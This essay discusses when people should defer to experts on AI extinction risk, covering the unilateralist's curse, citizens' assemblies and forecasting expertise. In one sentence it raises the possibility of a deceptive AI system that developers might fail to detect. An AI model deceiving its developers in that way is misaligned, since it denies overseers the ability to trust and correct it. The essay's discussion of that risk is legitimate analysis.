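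A person's own opinion can still be useful when they prefer an expert's. In the essay *Local Trust*, a doctor tells a patient that a treatment has a 70% chance of working. The patient may think that estimate is better than any they could have made alone, yet still improve on it by using what they know of their own medical history. The novice's opinion also helps in the yes-or-no example. When the novice and the expert agree, the probability that they are right is 0.42/0.54, or about 78%, compared with 70% for the expert alone.

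### Peers, and people who only seem to be worse judges

For cases of partial deference, Elga asks people to set aside their reasoning about the disputed question and estimate their chance of being right if they and the adviser disagreed. In the earlier example, the novice's estimate would be 39%. If the estimate is 50%, Elga calls the adviser an epistemic peer and thinks people should give the peer's conclusion the same weight as their own.

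Elga's argument concerns two friends who judge the winners of a long series of horse races. Suppose one of them initially considers the other an equally good judge, but is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree. She would eventually become almost certain that she was the better judge, even though neither of them had checked a single result. Elga finds this absurd. He allows people to use what they learn about the circumstances of a disagreement, however. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one says that each share is $280, the other may reasonably stand by her answer of $28.

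Gregory Lewis, who was researching catastrophic biological risks at the time, argues in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that on almost every question people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer. Suppose that Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees and has heard all his reasons, is 40% confident. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right answer cannot depend on which of them one is. If Adam gave extra weight to the shape of the leaves, he would be counting it twice, since it is already part of his 80%.

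Larger groups do better still, because errors partly cancel out. If 100 people guess independently and their guesses centre on the truth, the typical error of their average is a tenth that of a single guess. The gain is smaller when people have copied one another. Lewis gives experts far more weight than peers, and compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the atomic clock has no reason to adjust its time towards the sundial's.

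Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" A poor track record does not justify dismissing them unless the critic has a better one, and neither does ideological bias if amateurs share it. Even a bias that affects only the experts may matter less than what they know. If it does disqualify them, another group may still be better placed to judge than the critic. For example, someone who distrusts researchers at AI companies because they own shares in those companies could turn to university researchers who own none.

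Lewis makes a strong reply to Yudkowsky's argument that bad incentives let institutions go wrong. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he writes that Yudkowsky needs two claims, that such failures are fairly common and that outsiders can reliably identify them. He mainly doubts the second. He thinks even the best contrarians are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. He gives no count of their successes and failures, so this is his impression of their record.

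Another objection to modesty is that it appears to be self-defeating. Lewis concedes that only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement accept a view like his, so a modest person should apparently give it up. He replies that many theories run into difficulty when applied to themselves, and he makes an exception for the question of how modest to be. He admits that this is inelegant.

Unprecedented risks are a harder case, and Lewis describes his own field as barely studied. If a question has no close experts, he suggests consulting more distant ones, or imagining many reasonable people looking into it and asking whether they would agree. This exercise may help people notice that they are too fond of their own argument, but they still have to use their own judgement to imagine what others would conclude. When rival camps disagree and nobody can tell which is better placed to judge,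 Lewis recommends little confidence in any answer.

Choosing the wrong kind of expert is another danger. Some astronomers once thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration required, but were not experts on whether anyone could build a rocket to produce it. Lewis therefore suggests that people use their own judgement to decide which smaller questions matter, then defer to specialists on each. On AI, someone might ask computer scientists whether developers can detect a deceptive system, and economists whether competition would push companies to release it anyway. The novice would still have to decide how the answers fit together, which is much of what people dispute.

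Elga's account gives people more room to disagree with clever opponents than Lewis's does. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, about whether people have souls, and about whether rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is intelligent and well informed but wrong about the last two questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too and does not count her as a peer on it. Elga says that if Ann sets aside the whole cluster of questions, she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's reliability.

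The dispute about AI is similar. Marshall thinks that longtermists are wrong about ethics and about how to reason, so on Elga's account he need not treat them as peers on questions about extinction. They can discount him on the same grounds. Elga accepts that people will mostly defer to advisers who already share their views on related matters, but thinks they should still defer far more than they do. On a subject like AI, where the disagreement extends to many related questions, each side can follow his method and still trust its own experts.

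### Replacing one's reasons or weighing the expert's

Philosophers also disagree about what should happen to a person's own reasons once they defer. In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace those reasons. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops without weighing their hurry or the cost of a ticket. Those considerations still exist, but they no longer count towards the decision. Similarly, a patient who accepts a doctor's authority would not treat the diagnosis as one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest.

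Zagzebski relies on an argument by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose people know that an authority is more reliable than they are, and they give its view some extra weight but still make up their own minds. They will make mistakes as often as the authority does where they end up agreeing with it, and as often as before where they still overrule it. They can therefore match its record only by following it every time. In the example of the 60% novice and the 70% expert, a novice who deferred in a random half of their disagreements would get 65 answers out of 100 right, while one who always deferred would get 70.

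Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashed green 75% of the time and the subjects had to predict its colour. Rats always chose green and were right 75% of the time. Humans tried to match the pattern by choosing green on about 75% of the trials, which would make them right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey replies that people could do as well as the rats without discarding their reasons, by giving the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighed them. They could do even better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and says the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only see that the advice is mad by comparing it with other things they know, and Lackey points out that this is just weighing evidence.

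Novices should apply Lackey's exception carefully, because they can feel certain and still be wrong. On yes-or-no questions, overruling an expert improves a novice's record only if the novice is right more than half the time when doing so. People who refuse to take 4,000 pills an hour will easily meet that standard, but those who are certain that AI is harmless because someone can always unplug it may not.

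Her other objections concern people who choose the wrong authority. Someone who grows up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders know best. On Zagzebski's account, it could then be rational for them to accept whatever the leaders teach, and contrary evidence would have no effect. If they later lost faith in the leaders, they would have little knowledge of their own to rely on, because they would have had no reason to gather any. A milder version of this could happen in any close-knit movement, including one concerned with AI.

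Lackey would treat experts as advisers. In a trial, the prosecution and the defence may each call an expert, and the jurors weigh both opinions. An adviser should be able to explain the reasons for a conclusion and answer questions about it. Lackey describes an oncologist who relies on a competent colleague's word when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct and she knows it, but she could not answer the patient's questions because she has not seen the test results. Lackey thinks she should not simply assert the diagnosis as his expert. An AI researcher who repeats a famous colleague's forecast without being able to defend it is in much the same position.

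Hardwig might object that a novice cannot weigh reasons they do not understand. Lackey answers that a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue may still have evidence that the forensic scientist is reliable, and may give her testimony so much weight that it settles the matter. In such a case, Lackey's juror and Zagzebski's follower would reach the same belief. Their beliefs would diverge when new evidence appeared, because only the juror could use it.

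Lackey is less convincing when she says that treating experts as advisers makes them easier to identify. Novices can often tell who explains a subject clearly and listens to their concerns, even if they cannot tell who is right. Such an adviser helps them understand the dispute but can still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

### What deference does to a group

Deference can serve each person well and still harm the group. One reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn. Each guess mixes the person's own noisy observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more weight people give to the average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. But each person does better by copying the average unless the others already give it more than about 78% of the weight. The reader notes that the result depends on the details of the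 model, but it shows how people could make a shared estimate worse by sensibly relying on it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, thinks that something like this happened among people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. When people asked him in about 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, he gave an elaborate account of how it would help make AI safe. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because he found it interesting and knew mathematics. He believes that many people deferred to Yudkowsky in this way and so all made the same mistake of putting too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

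People who repeat one another's views can create a false consensus. Benson-Tilsen says that most of the money and effort spent on preventing extinction by AI is spent on the assumption that AGI will arrive within a decade. He suspects that many people who make this forecast are repeating one another. A critic can answer a named person's argument but has trouble answering what Benson-Tilsen calls an "amorphous unaccountable ooze". He has seen the same thing among people uneasy about genetic engineering. Some seem to oppose it because others do, but feel they should have a moral conviction of their own, so they invent reasons and replace them when they fail.

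Benson-Tilsen accepts that people will defer, since nobody can investigate everything, but asks them to be open about it. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, published in November 2025, he suggests that people who are challenged on a borrowed opinion should name the person they got it from and send the critic there. They should also say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as a visible error in the argument or a history of plausible claims that turned out to be false. Such evidence could change the mind of an outsider who cannot follow the debate about AI. He compares the expert to a steward who looks after someone else's property and whom the owner can dismiss.

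He also recommends looking for an argument that does not depend on the disputed expertise. Someone who can't tell whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10% might still be sure that a private company has no right to impose either risk. That person can argue for regulation without deferring to any forecaster, although they still need some reason to think the chance is not negligible.

Wei Dai, who has worked on some of the same decision theory problems as Yudkowsky, objected in the comments. Benson-Tilsen had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the risk, but Dai thought people should not have deferred to him on strategy at all. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky wrongly believed that a small team could win a race to build safe AI, ignored how his attempt would inspire others to join the race, and wrote so confidently that he encouraged people to defer too much. Dai said these mistakes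 seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them in public. People who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied the questions for themselves first.

Benson-Tilsen answered that he had spent years telling newcomers to defer less. He had chosen Yudkowsky as his example because deferring even to the best strategist had turned out badly. He also thought that each of Dai's questions could take a career to master. Both have a point. A student cannot become an expert on everything before choosing what to work on, but Dai's criticisms were available to anyone who looked for them. If people had openly said that they were following Yudkowsky, others could have shown them those criticisms more easily, though the followers might not have listened.

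### Keeping an impression apart from a belief

Deference can also make a group count the same opinion more than once. Suppose that Beatrice, who was 40% confident that the tree was an oak, defers to Adam's 80% by moving to 60%. Charlie then examines the tree, also comes to 40%, and averages his figure with theirs. He gets 60%, but the average of the three original judgements is about 53%. As Lewis explains, Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, because it already made up half of Beatrice's.

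Lewis's solution is for people to keep two figures, an impression based on their own assessment of the evidence and an all-things-considered belief that also takes account of what other people think. Beatrice would tell Charlie that her impression is 40% and her belief is 60%, and he would use the 40%. Benson-Tilsen likewise advises people who adjust a probability because of others' opinions to also share the unadjusted one.

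On AI, a person's own estimate of the risk could be far from the one she reaches after taking her peers' opinions into account. Suppose an engineer studies the evidence and estimates a 30% chance of catastrophe, while 19 colleagues she considers her peers have independently reached an average of 5%. If she gives all 20 opinions equal weight, her belief should be about 6%. She should still tell people about the 30%, because she may have noticed something her colleagues missed, and others cannot examine her reasons if she keeps quiet. But if she uses the 30% to decide whether to resign, she is acting on a figure she thinks is probably too high.

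The distinction also answers a common complaint about modesty, that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes a tension between thinking for oneself and wanting the truth, because relying on somebody else is typically the best way to find an answer. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, argues that people who form their own impressions may not improve their own chances of being right, but can benefit the group by giving others something new to learn from.

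It may be hard to live this way. Lewis suspects that people who do groundbreaking research often need to be overconfident, since few can spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who tries to live this way. Sumner thinks he should keep arguing for his own theories because that is how the profession learns. But he adds that if economists like him ever became dictators, they should carry out the policy that most economists favour instead of their own.

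## The case for deciding together rather than alone

Sumner asks economists in power to show restraint, and some people ask the same of anyone who could impose a dangerous technology on everybody else. They may agree that nobody knows enough about extinction by AI to deserve deference, but they think the public should then decide together, rather than each person alone. This is because everybody faces the danger, and because careful people who each act on their own judgement can do harm that most of them would have voted to prevent.

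### How careful people cause harm by acting separately

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models the claim about careful people mathematically. In their example, 20 countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. That country may be as careful and public-spirited as the rest, but its estimate of the net benefit was the highest. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of many well-meaning people can do it alone, based on their own estimate.

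Let V be the true value of an act to the common good, and suppose that V is negative, so it would be better if nobody did it. Each of N people sees V plus a random error, and their errors are independent. Anyone who sees a positive value acts. The chance that a given person makes this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Everyone holds back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that somebody acts is

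P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose any one of several people can carry out a harmful act alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. With five people, the probability that someone acts is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty, it is 88%. If the act is instead beneficial and each of five people has a 10% chance of failing to see that, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases.

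Similarly, bidders at an auction may estimate an item's value correctly on average, but the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to pay too much. Lewis's case for modesty relied on averages, which usually become more accurate as a crowd grows. When anyone can act alone, however, the person with the highest estimate decides, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger crowd.

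Australia's rabbits are a real example. Many people could have released rabbits there in the nineteenth century, but one landowner was enough. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another case is harder to judge. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public from having a say in nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake.

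Several AI companies could each build a system that endangers everyone. If every company follows its own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for the whole world. A company's choice affects whether the system exists only if every rival holds back, and in that case the company has the most reason to doubt its own estimate. If it argues that a rival would build the system anyway, then its own choice makes no difference to whether the system exists. The company might also argue that it would build the system more safely than a rival. The model can't be used to assess this argument, because it assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A company that expects to profit has a motive to overestimate V, so the real danger may be greater than the formula implies.

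### Pooling estimates, voting and holding back

The most obvious remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow and expensive, and they may not know who else could act. Sharing can also be the act in dispute, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that would help someone make a biological weapon. And people who have heard the same evidence often still disagree.

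People who can't confer can demand stronger evidence before they act. A sensible bidder asks what an item would be worth if nobody else had valued it as highly. Similarly, someone considering a risky act should ask what its value would be if everyone else who could do it had decided against it. Suppose two people can each carry out an act, such acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. One person's initial estimate is 0.54, where 1 is the standard deviation of the errors. Since half the variation in her estimates is error, her best guess from this alone is 0.27. But her choice only matters if the other person made a lower estimate and held back, which brings her best guess down to about zero. She should therefore act only if her initial estimate is above 0.54. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with four people the threshold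 rises to 1. They admit that few real decisions come with numbers that people could use in this way.

Their other remedy is to let the group decide what happens while each member keeps their own opinion. Their slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought". They call it moral deference, although nobody has to accept the group's moral conclusion. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of a harmful act stays at 10% however many people are involved. A majority vote does much better, as these figures from the model show:

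| People who could act | Chance of the harmful act if anyone may act alone | Chance if a majority must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | less than 0.0001% |

The last column depends heavily on people making their mistakes independently. If all five voters had learned about the danger from the same misleading book, a vote would not correct the error. Voting can make matters worse when people are more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five people has a 60% chance of error, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time. Nobody can yet check whether people are more likely to be wrong than right about extinction by AI.

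When a vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest obeying existing laws and customs that discourage people from acting alone, or imagining how a vote would go and following the likely result. An imagined vote is a weak safeguard because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it can still restrain someone who knows they are unusually optimistic. People can also create a procedure where none exists, as American biologists did when they suspended some gene-splicing research in 1974 until a meeting at Asilomar could discuss its safety.

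### Acts the argument does not cover

The curse concerns acts that one person can carry out even if everyone else objects. It gives people little reason to keep quiet, vote with the majority or stay in a job they think is wrong. A single vote rarely decides an election, and an AI company can replace an engineer who resigns. But the curse does apply to sharing dangerous information, because one person can release it to everybody. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a hugely powerful explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, and so set Britain's atomic bomb project in motion on his own judgement. The curse applies to that disclosure, but not to his later resignation from the Manhattan Project, which carried on without him.

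This also explains why the argument does not count against the people Arendt admired. They refused to take part in murder, and refusing put no one in new danger. Someone can let a group decide which risky projects go ahead and still refuse to commit a crime that the group demands.

The argument applies to violence against AI developers, because one person who has privately concluded that it is justified can carry it out. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a criminal complaint alleging that a 20-year-old man travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home on 10 April 2026, and carried a document calling for AI executives to be killed. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF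 home* (2026) reports that the home belongs to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the accused has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis.

When everyone has to agree, the curse works in reverse. Suppose five countries must all approve a beneficial treaty on AI, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it. At least one will block it 41% of the time. With twenty countries, that rises to 88%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. People who want to decide together therefore have good reason not to insist on unanimity.

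Whistleblowers are the hardest case for the argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the lone acts that turned out well and forget the failures. They also say that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported Ellsberg. They accept that the unilateralist's curse may even have done good when people were too obedient, by offsetting some of their timidity.

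An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, observes that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. An AI company could use it against an employee who wanted to publish evidence that the company's system is dangerous. But a company that decides alone to build such a system is open to the same criticism, and its decision affects far more people.

### From the people who can act to the people who bear the risk

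A vote avoids the unilateralist's curse even if only the people capable of the act take part. The heads of five AI companies could vote among themselves and leave the rest of humanity with no say. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of three people who could carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. They add that such a vote can exclude people who could have become capable of the project but stopped working towards it because they thought it was a bad idea. Researchers who refused to work on advanced AI, for example, would have no vote on it.

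"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" leaves open who should vote. The curse can explain why a decision should not rest with whoever is most optimistic, but showing that the decision belongs to the public takes a further argument.

*Science for the Post-Normal Age*, a 1993 article by the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, distinguishes three kinds of problem by how uncertain the facts are and how much depends on the decision. When both are low, applied science is enough, as when an engineer looks up the strength of a steel beam. When either is moderately high, people also need professional judgement, such as a surgeon's decision about how to operate on an unusual patient. When either is very high, people enter what Funtowicz and Ravetz call post-normal science, in which the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes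 are high and the decision is urgent. The name refers to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles by methods that their whole field accepts.

Normal science relies on peer review, in which specialists check each other's work. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that this isn't enough for post-normal problems, because specialists who share a method may also share its blind spots, and the method may not suit the problem. They proposed an "extended peer community" of everyone who has a stake in the issue and is willing to discuss it. Its members would help judge the quality of the evidence and could contribute their own, such as local knowledge, survey results or documents that journalists had uncovered. Scientists would still do the science, but they would no longer decide alone whether it was good enough to act on.

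Extinction by AI fits their description well, but their proposal is most convincing when outsiders know something that the specialists have missed. People who live beside a chemical plant know when the air smells strange and whose children are ill. Nobody has comparable local knowledge of human extinction. Members of the public are still useful critics, because they know how AI is changing their own work and can ask why a company's safety test should reassure them, but this doesn't make them better forecasters.

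Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, law and politics, reached a similar conclusion in her 2003 essay *Technologies of Humility*. By "technologies" she meant methods that governments use to make decisions. She thought they relied too heavily on "technologies of hubris", such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which concentrate on what experts can measure and leave the rest out. An official who reads that a disaster has a probability of one in a million may not notice that the analysts considered only the kinds of accident they had already thought of. Jasanoff wanted governments to supplement these methods with questions about four things:

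- **Framing:** what the problem is taken to be, and who defined it.
- **Vulnerability:** who is likely to suffer, and why some people are less able to protect themselves.
- **Distribution:** who gets the benefits and who bears the costs.
- **Learning:** how people can learn from experience when they explain the same events differently.

These questions matter for AI even if forecasters can't agree on the chance of extinction. Suppose an official must decide whether to permit a new system, and advisers put the risk at anything from 0.1% to 10%. The official can still find out whether the company's shareholders would receive most of the profits while people in other countries shared the danger, and whether anyone had consulted those people. Jonas treated ignorance of a technology's effects as a reason for restraint, whereas Jasanoff treated it mainly as a reason to involve more people and examine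 the assumptions behind the forecasts. But her four questions do not tell the official what to do if the people involved still disagree.

### Making public support a condition

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin (2026),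 in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

Under this proposal, scientists would judge the probability of catastrophe, *p*, and the public would judge whether it was below an acceptable limit, *t*. The ban would stay in place unless scientists thought a system safe and the public wanted it. This division of labour is sensible, but the statement sets no test for either condition. Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about the danger, and it is unclear how much disagreement of this kind a "broad" consensus allows. If nearly every scientist had to agree, a few dissenters could block a beneficial system indefinitely, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which a few actors can release a harmful one.

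It is just as unclear which public would have to agree. The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement, although superintelligence would affect every country. In the poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the press that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show this, because people who do not support unregulated development may be undecided or may want only modest rules. The 64% figure is better evidence of support for the statement, but a poll records what people think before they have heard the arguments on both sides.

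### What people propose after hearing the evidence

Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people think after hearing the arguments. Organisers choose a small group partly by lot and give its members several days to question experts, discuss the issues and agree on proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025.

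The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. In response, 734 people completed a questionnaire and 177 offered to give up four days. The organisers chose 40 of these volunteers by a lottery, weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting was necessary because the volunteers weren't typical. About 49% of them had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who completed the questionnaire, and fewer placed themselves on the political right. In the final group, 37.5% had a university-level education. Weighting can't correct every difference, since people who give up two weekends to discuss AI may differ from their neighbours in ways that nobody measured.

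The members spent the first weekend learning about AI and identifying the main issues. They spent the second choosing five issues and writing proposals. They approved 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the preamble to their report, they called AI a good servant but a bad master and asked for limits on the decisions that AI systems can make by themselves.

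None of the 20 proposals mentions human extinction or would stop companies from building more capable systems. Yet 63% of the members of the public who completed the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Perhaps the assembly members thought that Switzerland could do little about it, or that jobs and fraud were more urgent. The programme may also have affected what they discussed. The main expert speaker, Marcel Salathé, came from the centre that organised the assembly, and his introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects.

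A deliberative poll combines a survey with balanced briefings, small-group discussions and sessions with experts. *People Shaping AI* describes one that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. The subject was AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action.

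Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and other companies took part in the project, so the participants' views could reach people who design AI products. But the published findings concern how companies should deploy agents, and a group that discusses only deployment can't decide whether the companies should build a more dangerous system.

A month earlier the same lab had consulted 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about rules for AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares them with control groups of 273 and 67 people, which helps separate the effects of deliberation from those of events in the news. The members of the Swiss assembly viewed AI more favourably by the end. That may be because they learned something that reassured them, or because they spent four days as guests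 of people who work on AI.

Other organisers invite people who already have a stake in the subject, which is closer to what Funtowicz and Ravetz had in mind. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people. Such a group may contain more relevant knowledge than one chosen by lot, but it gives more influence to people who are already organised.

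### Whether the public can do without experts

The public has to learn about AI from other people, and if one novice can't tell real experts from pretenders, forty novices together may not manage it either. Whoever chooses the speakers has great influence over what they hear. The Swiss assembly asked for sustained funding for AI research and named EPFL, its host, among the institutions that might receive it. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and the request does not prove that the organisers steered them. But people who have heard mainly one expert's account may not know what that expert left out.

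Organisers can reduce this problem by letting opposing camps choose some of the speakers and question each other's claims in front of the members. For the Stanford poll on AI agents, academics and outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. Governments could also give assemblies summaries of the evidence from international scientific panels. The members would still rely on experts for facts, but they would hear where the experts disagree. They need less help deciding how much danger to accept in return for better medicine or cheaper goods.

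Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a similar division. Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, because this takes detailed knowledge, often has to happen quickly, and may involve information that would be dangerous to share widely.

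Some people who worry about extinction doubt that public involvement will help. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the commentator Anton Leicht fears a popular movement would drop extinction in favour of more familiar concerns and damage experts' credibility. A poll cited in the article found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and that organised groups will shape the result. Both may be right. A public that takes control of AI policy might regulate data centres and chatbots for children while neglecting the danger Leicht cares about most. If people had heard the evidence and still put other problems first, experts could try to persuade them, but would need some further reason to overrule them.

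### Delay, and what to do in the meantime

Deliberation takes time. The Swiss organisers had to write to thousands of people and wait weeks for replies before the members could meet, and they published the report three months after the last session. The members warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics. DemNext's *New Paper* calls deliberative processes "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale". It introduces a paper by Claudia Chwalisz and three co-authors, who think AI could help strengthen deliberation but warn that too much automation would deprive citizens of practice in reasoning together. The Stanford researchers used an AI-assisted platform for their poll on agents, while the Swiss members deliberated without AI.

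Xiyue proposes dealing with the problem of speed by setting limits in advance. An assembly could decide which emergency powers officials may use if an AI system causes a disaster, and for how long. Officials could then act within hours and answer to the public later. Rules written for emergencies that somebody has imagined may not cover a danger without precedent, but other rules don't require an accurate forecast. For example, an assembly could decide that any emergency order expires after 30 days unless parliament renews it.

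However, no assembly has authority over the whole world. If each country makes its own democratic decision about advanced AI, the most permissive country may decide for everyone, so the unilateralist's curse applies to nations too. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that deferring to national laws can have this result. A treaty could prevent it, but the countries that wanted to go ahead would have the strongest reason not to sign.

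Delay also favours whoever is already acting. AI companies can keep training new systems while the public deliberates, and by the time an assembly reports, the companies may already have made the choice it was meant to consider. A temporary halt would prevent this, but a halt is also a decision and has drawbacks, especially for people whom a delayed medical discovery might have saved. The case for a halt is stronger if the technology's harm would be irreversible and its benefits could wait.

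Even without a halt, people at AI companies have to make decisions before the public does. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that these people promote a vote and accept the result if one is held. An executive who thinks a new system is probably safe could delay its release and ask the government for a ruling. An engineer who thinks the system is dangerous could refuse to work on it, tell a regulator, or campaign for a public decision. Each of these steps gives other people more time or information to decide, without imposing a new danger on them.

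## Whether anyone has shown expertise on AI risk

An engineer who has to act before the public decides wants to ask someone how dangerous her company's next system is. According to the first step of the argument against relying on experts, nobody can give her a trustworthy answer. But her question includes what today's systems can do, how fast they will improve and whether they will cause a catastrophe, and someone can be an expert on the first of these without being an expert on the last.

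### How people become experts

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the mistakes of confident professionals, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were remarkably good. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop real skill only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and they have enough practice and feedback to learn what the cues mean. For example, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could recognise a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, because infected babies show early signs and the nurses had seen many infected babies.

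People who trade individual shares get constant feedback but have few reliable cues, because prices already reflect public information. Long-range political forecasters do badly too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think this is because history is too complex for anyone to forecast that far ahead.

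Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, a physician often predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and he was usually right because he had infected them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands. Predictions about AI could come true in a similar way. A company that expects a rival to build a dangerous system may hurry to build one first.

Professionals cannot detect these problems from how sure they feel, because people are often confident without being skilled. Most professionals are skilled at only part of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing fraud.

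Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. People can also use a well-tested theory to predict things they have never experienced, as when an astronomer calculates the path of a newly discovered comet. An expert on AI catastrophe would therefore need either feedback from similar cases or a theory that had already made successful predictions.

### What today's systems can do

Researchers who test current AI systems meet both conditions. They can give a system the same task a thousand times, change one word of the instructions and see the effect within minutes. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long software tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. Other researchers can run similar tests and compare the results.

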